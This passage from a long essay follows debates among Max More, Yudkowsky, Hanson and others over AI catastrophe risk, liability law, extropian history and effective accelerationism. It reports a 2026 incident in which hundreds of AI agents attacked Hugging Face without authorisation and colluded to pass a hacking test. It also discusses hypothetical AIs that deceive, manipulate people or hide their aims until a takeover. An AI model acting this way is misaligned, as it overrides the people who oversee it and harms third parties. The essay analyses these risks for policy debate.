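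Krishnan acknowledges the problem, writing that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", as they do in financial crises. He therefore limits his equation to an AI that is smart enough to matter but not so smart that people are insignificant beside it. Yudkowsky, however, fears the kind of AI that this limit excludes. Krishnan also considers the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake of splitting an event into so many steps that it looks improbable however likely it is. He replies that people can adjust each probability with the others in mind. They can, but then they are no longer treating the conditions as independent, and the coin-toss probabilities should be higher.

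Some of the eight conditions may also be unnecessary. Two or three hostile AIs could be as dangerous as a single one. An AI would not have to improve itself if engineers improved it, and a sufficiently powerful one could stop deceiving people once they could no longer switch it off. The last column of the table leaves out these three conditions.

Other conditions have become more likely since Krishnan wrote. He described ChatGPT as entirely reactive, but companies now run AI agents that pursue long tasks on computers with little supervision. If AI is now certain to be agentic and able to act in the world, and the other six conditions stay at 50%, the product rises to 1.6%. Krishnan expected most of his variables to change with time, and he thought people would probably see an AI smarter than themselves eventually. He started writing with the feeling that AI safety concerns were silly, but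 listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people with those concerns.

### Separate routes to catastrophe

Wood objected to multiplying probabilities at all. He sorted the ways an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups: somebody misconfigures or hacks it, its design is flawed, it meets conditions its makers had not foreseen, or it interacts with other AIs in unexpected ways. He said that the probabilities of these failures add up.

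He gives no percentages, but suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 18.5%. (Adding the four figures gives 20%, which double-counts cases where two routes both lead to disaster.) Here, correlation lowers the total. If a single cause, such as one careless company, lay behind all four routes, they would tend to happen together or not at all, and the total would fall towards 5%.

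Wood complicates his case by saying that the collapse would come from a combination of adverse developments in two or more of his factors, because the probability of a combination calls for multiplying. If each of four independent factors has a 5% chance of going wrong and a catastrophe needs at least two to go wrong, its probability is only 1.4%. If each factor has a 30% chance, the probability is 35%. Wood may well think the chances are closer to 30%, but then his case depends on those higher estimates rather than on adding the factors together.

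Both methods fit into one calculation, in which each route to catastrophe is a chain of conditions and a catastrophe happens if every condition in at least one chain is met. The risk then depends on how many routes there are and how long each one is. A short route adds much more to the risk than a long one. If a route required eight independent coin tosses to all land heads, it would take about 52 such routes to reach the 18.5% that four routes give at 5% each.

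More conceded much of this in a comment below Wood's article. He wrote that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach", and that he had explained it in the essay but ended up avoiding it and presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought multiplying was mostly appropriate for the specific prediction of AI doom, which was all he had meant to address. But he agreed that adding made a lot of sense for the full range of AI risks, and he wondered how much he and Wood really disagreed.

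This is a fair defence of the essay, but it is awkward for his policy. If a particular scenario is improbable, people have good reason not to panic about it. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI has to consider the combined risk from every scenario, including those in which people misuse an obedient machine. The doom prediction may also cover more than one route to disaster. Yudkowsky does not predict which aim a superintelligence would have or which weapon it would use, and he thinks that a very wide range of aims would end badly. His main assumption is that nobody can reliably give the machine a safe aim. More has to argue that somebody can, or that other obstacles would stop the machine anyway.

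### What trade with a superintelligence would be worth

One obstacle might be a superintelligent AI's interest in keeping people alive. According to Cannon, More's spring essay cites comparative advantage as an incentive for such an AI to cooperate. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 50 meals in an hour, while a person can make one chip or two meals. The AI gives up two chips for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a chip, so the person should cook. Both gain if they trade one chip for one meal. The person can cook two meals in an hour and trade them for two chips, instead of making one chip. The AI gets two meals for two chips, instead of giving up four chips to cook them itself.

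But the principle does not guarantee that the person earns enough to live on. The AI will never give more than two chips for a meal, since it could cook the meal itself in the time it takes to make two chips. The person therefore earns at most four chips an hour, which the AI can make in less than two and a half minutes. The trade gains the two of them only three chips an hour in total, however they divide it. The person also uses land and energy. If these could run even a twentieth of another such machine, they would yield five chips an hour, and the AI would gain more by having them than by trading with the person. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them.

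Unlike a horse, a person can own property. Someone who owned the land could rent it to the AI and live well without cooking, but someone who owned nothing would have to live on four chips an hour or less. So if the law binds the AI, people's safety depends mostly on what they own and on whether governments share out some of the new wealth. If it doesn't, the gains from trade are too small to stop the AI from taking the land. Yudkowsky assumes the law won't bind the AI, and comparative advantage gives little reason to doubt his account of how that would end. More's argument is better for the early years of the surge he expects, when machines would still need people to build power stations and repair robots, and human work would be worth much more than four chips an hour.

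### Many AIs instead of one

More had a second reply in case trade failed. Cannon reports that More expected many competing AIs with conflicting goals, and so thought people had greatly exaggerated the threat of a singleton, a single agent too powerful for any other to check.

Hanson had defended a similar expectation against Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). His main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team to build better tools and use them to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. Yet his team never came close to dominating any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones,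 and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He added that information leaks between competitors, and that the more they learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it and the closer together they stay.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did not improve the minds designing them, whereas human brains had taken over the world. He also pointed out that designs and computers give different kinds of advantage. Many people can use the same design, but an AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. On that view, a leaked design helps a rival only if the rival still has computers to run it on.

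Hanson has been right so far about the laboratories, which copy one another quickly and are only months apart. This supports More's case only in part, because people also need the AIs to restrain one another, and a recent incident suggests that having many AIs will not be enough to ensure that.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised six-day attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The figure comes from an August review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a test of their hacking ability.

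These agents could have checked one another, but hundreds of them cooperated instead. They all belonged to one company and were trying to pass the same kind of test, so their goals hardly conflicted. That makes the incident poor evidence that AIs from rival companies would join forces. But it is evidence against treating many agents as many independent competitors. A thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw, and for More's purposes they are closer to one agent than to a thousand. Krishnan had said that the idea of multiple AIs naturally coordinating was mostly speculative fiction, a claim that is harder to defend after the July incident.

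Even AIs that were real rivals might not protect people, just as two empires with conflicting goals can still divide a country between them. A weaker party benefits from a balance of power only if some stronger party wants it to survive, so adding more AIs would not help if all of them had aims that ignored people. More's argument therefore still requires someone to make at least some powerful AIs care about human interests. In the January 2026 debate, participants who disagreed with Yudkowsky proposed a more deliberate defence than rivalry, which Mindplex describes as a "technological immune system". People would prepare protections in advance, such as vaccines against engineered germs and "lawyer bots" against dangerous AI.

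### The safeguards More prefers

Wood thought the June essay left people with two choices, to stop in fear or to hurry towards the benefits. He compared AI to a river full of alligators with a fertile valley beyond it, and wanted travellers to look for a safe place to build a bridge. More rejected this reading, replying that the last part of his essay lists measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He added that someone who only wanted speed would exempt AI companies from liability, whereas he wanted them held liable.

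More's plan centres on liability. In the passage he quoted to Wood, he says that society should hold the creators and users of AI accountable under "existing liability (including product recall)", common-law remedies, and property and contract law, which might need clarifying. He also lists insurance and other ways of compensating accident victims. According to Cannon, More's position in the spring essay was also to oppose connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, prefer special-purpose AI to general AI, and want reasonable transparency from the industry. He also agreed with Sam Altman that the best decisions would depend on how the technology developed.

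Special-purpose AI is probably the most effective of these against doom, because it removes several of Krishnan's conditions at once. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins has no goals in the wider world and no reason to deceive anyone. But companies have preferred general systems, which customers can use for almost anything. They will not switch to the special-purpose systems More prefers unless somebody pays or requires them to. Liability would give them a reason to switch only if courts found that general systems cause more damage.

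Keeping powerful AI away from dangerous systems is sensible too, but it works only if the AI stays where people put it. In July OpenAI's agents reached the computers of a company that had no part in the test. Even if the owners of a power station refuse to connect an AI to their controls, one might still break in.

Transparency conflicts with More's suggestion that companies keep some of their research confidential. A company could satisfy both aims fairly well by disclosing its accidents and safety tests while keeping its training methods secret. But a rival may learn what is possible from a published test, and neither Cannon in the summary nor More in the comment says who would decide what to publish.

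Product recall fits poorly with a plan to avoid regulators. US companies often recall defective cars and toys voluntarily, but they know that a federal agency can order a recall. Courts mostly award money after an injury. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, but once the company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

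More does not need any one of these measures to be perfect. In the 2026 debate, Yudkowsky's opponents defended what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes but few failures pass through all of them. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of failures let through only one in a thousand. Like the earlier multiplication, this calculation assumes independence. The holes in a factory's safety system line up by accident, but a machine trying to escape would look for places where they did. Mindplex contrasts the model with Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. He has a reason for the demand, since nobody could repair the layers after a failure that killed everyone. But it would also rule out a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a risk most people would accept in return for a cure for ageing.

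### Harm, ruin and the behaviour of regulators

More's June essay repeats his old complaint that precautionary rules stop people from learning by trial and error. Wood answered that regulation can take account of how large a failure might be. He agrees that people should let a failure happen and learn from it if it would be local and cause only "harm", but he thinks they need to act more cautiously beforehand if it could be global and cause "ruin". Cascio and Sunstein had made much the same distinction in 2006 between reversible and irreversible mistakes.

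The distinction is right, although a laboratory may not know in advance which kind of failure it risks. Wood recommended studying how AI could cause ruin, where past regulation has succeeded and failed, and which features of AI have no precedent. More replied that all of this was compatible with his own proposals. He was right, because Wood's recommendations are for research and give no one the power to stop a laboratory.

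They disagreed about what would happen once somebody had that power. More wrote that most people first think of a central "Department of AI or similar", and that regulation by such a body is practically always harmful. He blamed agencies' incentives and the likelihood of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. He recommended the work of economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how officials and firms pursue their own interests through government, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic failure.

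The nuclear example supports only part of this. Critics of the commission say that it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities went on burning coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents. If so, the commission was too cautious for the reason More gave in 2005 when discussing drugs: officials get blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits. Capture is a different failure, since a commission captured by reactor builders would presumably have approved more reactors. A captured AI agency might be lenient with the leading laboratories while imposing heavy paperwork on their smaller competitors, which would harm innovation without improving safety much.

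Liability is also subject to politics. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the largest ones. AI companies have the same reason to ask for a cap. More is right that people should judge a regulator by how agencies behave in practice, but he should apply the same standard to liability and consider how legislatures treat it.

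### A harm that nobody survives to sue over

Liability is meant to make companies count the harm they might do to others. In its ordinary form, it adds no incentive to prevent an AI from killing everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. The people who run a laboratory would die too, so they already have a reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny share of the eight billion they are risking.

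Liability becomes a weaker deterrent well before extinction, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, the company's expected loss is $500 million, and it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is still $500 million. It has no stronger reason to prevent a disaster a hundred times worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil concludes that the present American system cannot handle catastrophic risk from AI, because he expects most of the harm to come in cases where compensation would not be feasible.

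Insurance can help because an insurer can pay victims more than a small company owns and will charge careless companies more. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance will probably not work without liability. A company that would owe its victims nothing has little reason to buy insurance. Liability and insurance therefore belong together, as in More's plan. Even then, an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay out.

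In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposed a stricter kind of liability for an AI that suddenly grows powerful. He compares such an AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Courts find it hard to judge how much care is enough with these, so they hold the owner strictly liable, which means the victim need not prove negligence. Hanson would add punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, and require companies to carry insurance. His formula for damages is (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ, where *H* is the harm, *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, agency, deception and fighting the owners for control, so the list overlaps with Krishnan's. If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2, and an AI does $9 million of damage with five signs contributing, its owners would pay $320 million.

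The purpose is to punish near misses. Hanson expects many smaller failures for every complete disaster, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil similarly argues for punitive damages, introduced by courts or legislatures, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries are small compared with a catastrophe, but the AI has used deceit and coercion that neither its makers nor its users wanted. A more capable AI might hide such behaviour until it could do more damage.

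The punitive damages needed to cover the risk of extinction would be enormous. If a court valued each life at $1 million, far less than American agencies do, eight billion deaths would cost $8,000 trillion. If a thousand near misses were expected for every extinction, a company would have to pay $8 trillion for each near miss to bear the full expected harm. Damages of $100 billion would be enough only if 80,000 near misses were expected for every extinction. No court could collect $8 trillion, so punitive damages cannot make a company bear the full expected harm. They could still bankrupt a company after a near miss, and that prospect may frighten managers who do not believe in extinction.

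A rule that severe could stop companies from building advanced AI at all. In a reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong first considered his proposal close to a total ban. On reflection, the contributor supported it as a modest improvement on any likely pause, with compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. This seems about right, because large companies could probably get some of that insurance, though it would be expensive, and they would have to persuade a sceptical outsider that their systems were safe.

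For liability to work, near misses must also happen in time. One critic objects in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a hostile superintelligence would not cause trouble for its company before its takeover had succeeded. Weil admits, in another piece for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also says that it cannot reasonably make a laboratory pay for having pushed its rivals into a more reckless race. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that companies might prevent the warning shots without removing the danger. The drug company, for example, could retrain its AI never to pressure volunteers without changing the AI's general tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore set the highest damages for harms that a company can prevent only by reducing the larger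 risk too.

These proposals are meant for cases like the attack on Hugging Face. The harm was limited, the victim survived and could sue, and the agents' behaviour would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. So near misses do happen, at least with today's systems. But under the "existing liability" that More relies on, Hugging Face might recover little beyond its own losses. American law generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects existing law to work well in some respects but to punish the wrong people or leave victims uncompensated in others, so it wants Congress to act. More wants the law clarified "as needed", which would have to include rewriting some of it.

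The strongest version of liability also looks more like regulation than More might want. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil was to present a framework on 27 February in which compulsory insurance increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Before a company could release a model, somebody would have to measure those capabilities and decide how much cover the company needed, and an official would have to stop companies that had none. Private insurers could do the measuring, and because they compete, one overcautious insurer would not restrict the whole industry as an overcautious agency would. But the rule would still restrict a company before its product had hurt anyone, which is what Wood wanted when the possible result is ruin.

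## AI-risk thinkers and effective accelerationists with extropian roots

When More wrote against a shutdown in 2023, he had known Yudkowsky, now his opponent on the issue, for more than twenty-five years, since Yudkowsky joined the Extropians mailing list as a teenager. Extropy Institute ran the list, and its members hoped for very long lives, greater intelligence and minds that could outlast the human body. Some of them now want to stop the race to superintelligence, while others want to speed it up.

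### Who took part

The extropians mailing list ran to about 256,000 messages, according to the programmer who built a searchable archive of it (*an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*). Histories usually name Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the members, and the records support this. Finney and colleagues' selection from the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity includes four posts by Hanson and two by Yudkowsky. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants. The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025) adds Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

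In reply to a suggestion that the extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much, More said that people in the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural networks. He claimed too much, because Minsky had worked on AI since the 1950s and nobody has proved who invented Bitcoin, although Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, all members, are the most common candidates. The list's influence on the argument about AI risk is easier to establish. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, members had covered much of today's debate by 1996, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing in 2008 about questions they had discussed on the list ten years earlier.

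### What Yudkowsky wanted at first

More and Vita-More told Mills and Warner's podcast that Yudkowsky was 15 or 16 when they first knew him. He wrote to the list in the middle of the night so his parents would not find out. He also visited the couple in California, wearing Orthodox Jewish clothes, and More thought Yudkowsky was desperate to leave his Orthodox home.

Yudkowsky's upbringing also gave him much in common with More. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his father saying that today's system would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to Ehrlich and other prophets of scarcity. He had therefore known the argument from failed predictions since childhood, and cannot simply have overlooked it when he came to think that AI was an exception.

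At 17, Yudkowsky was already impatient with the other extropians. After someone praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*, members of the extropian list debated whether to introduce themselves. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, wrote to the person directly, complaining that "actually DOING something" was apparently a foreign concept to the others. He argued that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than the material plenty that nanotechnology promised.

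In the spring of 1999 he started a separate list for "Singularitarians". Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), describes a "common goal of reaching the Singularity" and asks members to pool their time, brains, influence and money. In *Re: Nextropians*, a message to the extropians, he protested with mock fury at the loss of some early archives, which he thought future schoolbooks would need. He signed it "Heading for Singularity". He was not one of the passive Singularitarians whom More criticised three years later.

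Yudkowsky then co-founded the Singularity Institute and gave talks to technology companies about the importance of AI. Mills and colleagues play a recording in which he says that in a hundred million years people will remember the first AI, not who won the World Series. In their account, he had expected that people could control such a machine, then worked through the logic and concluded that they could not.

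Yudkowsky's change of mind was less simple than the sudden conversion from optimism that the podcast suggests. In January 1999, a few months before he launched his new list, he was already attacking "raving optimism" in his argument with More. He wanted superintelligence soon, but he did not think a hopeful attitude would make it safe. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that intelligence alone would not give a machine worthy goals. If that is right, speeding up AI leaves less time to work out how to give it better goals, and people who want superintelligence as Yudkowsky did have a reason to stop rather than hurry.

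### Whether people could correct the first mistake

More and Yudkowsky both think machines can become far more intelligent than people, and neither thinks the present human body and lifespan should be preserved for their own sake. They disagree on the narrower question of whether people could correct the first superintelligence after making a mistake in building it. More thinks they probably could, or that other agents would limit the damage. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

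Suppose, for illustration, that both men put the chance of giving the first superintelligence the wrong aims at 50%. If people could correct that mistake 99 times out of 100, the chance of permanent disaster would be 0.5%. If they could correct it only one time in ten, the chance would be 45%. Even on the generous assumption that a six-month delay would lead to the deaths of 0.4% of the world's population, the delay would break even by removing less than a hundredth of the 45% risk, but it would have to remove four fifths of the 0.5% risk. So two people with the same hopes, and even the same opinion of engineers, can reach opposite conclusions about a pause if they disagree about how often people could correct such a mistake.

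The economic limits and rival AIs that More expects may give people more time, but extra time helps only if they notice that something is wrong. A machine that behaved well for twenty years while it waited for robots and power stations would fit More's surge and still give nobody a chance to correct it. Conversely, people might survive a very sudden Singularity if the machine accepted correction. More's case for gradual change therefore doesn't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, although gradual change would make people more likely to find faults in weaker machines first.

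Other members of the Extropians mailing list, including Hanson and Bostrom, ended up between Yudkowsky and More. Hanson proposes heavy damages for near misses, and Bostrom favors a brief pause before full deployment. None of these four positions follows from being an extropian.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that advocates the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos", and Studio Dirt dates the movement's canonical Substack texts back to July 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who runs Extropic AI. By December 2023, the company had raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of computer for generative AI.

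Giulio Prisco, an extropian since the 1990s, welcomed effective accelerationism in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023). He wrote that it gave him the same feeling extropy had, and that he had looked for reasons not to join and found none.

More published an essay on e/acc on the group blog of Biostasis Technologies on 29 October 2024, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted his summary note. According to the note, e/acc has "unacknowledged roots" in extropian transhumanism and in several Singularitarian writers. More finds errors in the contrast its founders draw with transhumanism and criticises their call to follow the "will of the universe". But he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong". He also outlines his own version, "long/acc" or longevity accelerationism, which starts from the central importance of life extension.

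The following comparison is based on the two movements' own texts and is not More's. It helps explain how he could criticise the philosophy of e/acc and still approve of most of it.

Extropians never required intelligence to stay biological. More's 1990 definition of transhumanism already extended beyond the human form, and his magazine published Ralph Merkle on moving minds into computers. Verdon's movement is therefore mistaken to describe its lack of any particular allegiance to biology as "in contrast to transhumanism", as it does in a founding text that Turing Church quotes.

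Max More's goals differ from those of e/acc's founders. The founders start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter exposed to a flow of energy can reorganise itself to absorb more of it. They infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy (energy that can do work), and they want people to further this tendency. More also borrowed from thermodynamics, but only for a metaphor. His 1998 principles refer to "values centered on our well being" and define extropy without claiming that nature favours either.

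The appeal to the will of the universe is the weakest part of e/acc. If the universe will produce the civilisations e/acc wants whatever people do, the movement is unnecessary. If people can prevent them, a fact about energy flows gives them no reason not to. Doctors work against plenty of natural tendencies, and More has spent his career urging people to resist ageing. He describes faith as trust in an outside power to deliver a better future, which fits e/acc's trust in the will of the universe fairly well.

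A machine that killed everyone could also meet the goal of capturing free energy. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker might do so and then surround the stars with power stations, which would capture more free energy than any human civilisation. The founders of e/acc do say that a civilisation should convert the energy into "utility", but they would have to say whose, since paperclips would presumably have utility for the paperclip maker. The outcome would clearly fail More's goal, because human flourishing would have ended.

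More's principle of Self-Direction leaves each person free to change or stay the same. But the passages Turing Church quotes are about civilisations and moving "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to new materials so that it can reach the stars, with no special emphasis on whether anyone now alive takes part. The gap is much smaller in politics, since Prisco describes e/acc as radically libertarian and likes it partly for that reason.

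More is closest to the accelerationists on safety. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* contrasts AI-safety advocates, who follow the precautionary principle, with accelerationists, who argue that people will learn only by doing. More has argued much the same as the accelerationists since 2004, but he adds restraints, above all liability, so his position is compatible with slowing some projects down.

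Verdon calls e/acc a framework that others can adapt. The programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed a variant called d/acc, which puts defensive technologies first and so resembles what More recommended when he argued against Joy in 2000. Long/acc seems to be another adaptation, which replaces the will of the universe with the human purpose of living longer. Its supporters therefore have to ask whether faster AI development is more likely to save people or kill them, a question that accelerationists who care about capturing energy can ignore because their goal doesn't depend on who survives.

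### The TESCREAL dispute

Some critics think these quarrels matter less than what the two sides share. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

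Torres extends the criticism to e/acc. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, some reporters described a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists. In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig, Torres argues that the two groups have nearly the same vision of the future.

According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, the wider charge is that the bundle amounts to a secular religion in which people build heaven for themselves. Torres argues that someone who believes the end is paradise may accept almost any means of reaching it, including harm to people now alive. Gebru and Torres also connect the shared aims with twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine with no defined task, and they want researchers to build systems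 for particular purposes instead. More has also preferred special-purpose AI since at least 2023.

Brennan accepts part of the criticism. Yudkowsky disagrees about nearly everything with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Outsiders can easily miss such assumptions. Brennan compares them to the belief in elections that Republicans and Democrats share, which a medieval peasant would find more striking than the parties' disagreements.

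Brennan objects that people can share the premises of a conversation without sharing an ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists or extropians. Brennan also argues that Torres offers little evidence of anyone acting on the alarming thought experiments, and that the real disagreement is about facts. A person who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

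The grouping is a poor guide to people's positions on policy. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky, a member of the supposed bundle, than More is. The grouping is a better guide to aims. Yudkowsky, More and Verdon all hope that something more intelligent than present-day humans will eventually exist, so none of them speaks for people who never want that. Gebru and Torres are right to point this out.

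The charge of sacrificing the living mostly fails against More alone, because his usual argument for speed is that people now alive are dying of ageing. But the charge does fit his remark to Joy that mere survival was not enough. That remark comes close to what Torres fears, and More would do better to withdraw it than to blame his critics for pointing it out.

The charge that transhumanism is a religion is weaker. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* makes the charge in its title, but More pointed out in his comment on Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money started the institute. He had also warned in 2002 against treating the Singularity as a rapture. He rejects the word "utopia" and, according to *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, offers "extropia" instead, which fits his refusal to describe any final, perfect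 state.

More continues to object when others describe transhumanism in ways he does not recognise. In September 2025, he published "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism" on his Substack, criticising the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, and he has been writing a series called "True Transhumanism". *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* considers it futile for him to guard one definition, because the movement keeps splitting and thinkers such as Bostrom have become more influential. More has a good case against critics who attribute to him a belief he has rejected in print, but a weaker one against those who describe what other transhumanists believe, since they may know his definition and disagree with it. Even his old friend Prisco has moved away from the word "transhumanist" and would rather be called an extropian, as he reports in *A conversation with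 Max More*.

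## The 2025 essays on what slows the Singularity, and the evidence of 2026

While his old friends from the mailing list argued over whether to stop AI or speed it up, More returned to the question of how fast it could change the world. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on his Substack on 22 June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August, numbered as the first two parts of a series. He still expected a surge, as he had in 1998. But by 2025 companies were selling AI systems that could write programs and hold a conversation, so people can check some of his reasoning against what has happened.

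### Five brakes

More argues that five things slow the Singularity: the cost of fitting new technology into an existing economy, the slowness of organisations, regulation, human psychology and culture, and the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The first four take effect once somebody has built a capable machine and tries to use it, while the fifth takes effect earlier, in the laboratory.

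The economic brake comes mostly from equipment that still works. If a firm's old system costs $10 million a year to run, and an AI system would cost $6 million a year plus $30 million to install, switching would save $4 million a year. The firm would need seven and a half years to recover the installation cost, so it may sensibly wait. If the AI improves until it costs only $1 million a year to run, the firm would recover that cost in a little over three years. The brake therefore weakens as the technology improves, which is roughly what Vinge meant when he said that people would abandon even expensive old investments.

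Organisations are harder to change than equipment. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s often put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept driving every machine through the same shafts and belts. Productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which many did not do until the 1920s. Max More had seen companies make a similar mistake with customer-relations software. A firm that gives its staff an AI system but changes nothing else should also expect disappointing results.

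More has spent decades trying to loosen regulation, but he can consistently predict that it will slow AI and wish that it wouldn't. Most rules, though, concern what a company sells, not what it trains in its own data centre, and a company can start wherever the rules are lightest. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Engineers needed some of those eleven years to make the cars good enough. Other cities waited longer. Regulation of this kind delays a service's arrival in the last city far more than its launch in the first.

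People also distrust new technology or prefer what they know. Mindplex reports a complaint from the opening commentaries to More's January 2026 debate with Yudkowsky that institutions are stagnating while AI evolves rapidly. Sadie Stock, a younger commentator, made this complaint most strongly. In this account, universities restrict AI to protect traditional teaching instead of preparing students for a world full of it. A university can ban AI from an exam hall, but it has little control over what students do at home, so such resistance probably slows official adoption more than actual use.

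More raised the remaining obstacle in 1998, when he doubted that human-level machines would quickly design much better ones. *Singularity Analysis*, another contributor's reply to that year's symposium, quotes his doubt and tries to answer it. It bases its answer on one particular "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, rather than on AI in general. This is sensible, because "human-level" describes how well a machine performs, not whether it can usefully rewrite its own design. But the answer is then only as good as the seed AI's design, and today's commercial AI systems came from training on enormous amounts of data.

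### What the word "Singularity" covers

In the August essay, More tried to separate several ideas that people call the Singularity. In a sentence that a reader quotes in the comments, he asks whether an "IE" will follow human-level or superintelligent AI, and whether people can do anything to "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The letters evidently stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, the "wall" discussed in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil. More's new question was whether people could choose to keep the acceleration and avoid the explosion, which somebody who only wanted the fastest possible progress would have no reason to ask.

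Another reader doubted that change was accelerating at all. He thought daily life had changed at least as much between 1925 and 1975, when households gained television, air conditioning and washing machines, as in the next fifty years, which brought computers and phones. He also cited American productivity, which grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7% a year). He was wrong to claim that growth is always faster in the earlier of any two consecutive equal periods, since productivity grew much faster in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before.

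A reply that appears to be More's accepts the general point. He wrote that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and that AI might change that, "but so far we have seen no sign". He added that many believers expect a sudden break in the trend, a "phase change", instead of a smooth exponential. This is a fair description of their position, and it means that slow growth up to 2025 is evidence against Kurzweil's smooth curve but very little evidence against a sudden break caused by a machine nobody has built yet.

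### S-curves and exponentials

More returned to the subject in a conversation with Prisco on the *Turing Church podcast*, released on 2 May 2026. In the 1990s Prisco found the extropians' timetables too optimistic, but AI has since made him far more hopeful about all their favourite technologies, while More has become more cautious about the short term. More doubted that large language models, which learn to predict text, or transformers, the type of network inside most of them, would lead to superintelligence or soon solve a problem as complex as ageing. He also noted that, for regulatory and cultural reasons, the adoption of a technology often follows a slow S-curve rather than a smooth exponential.

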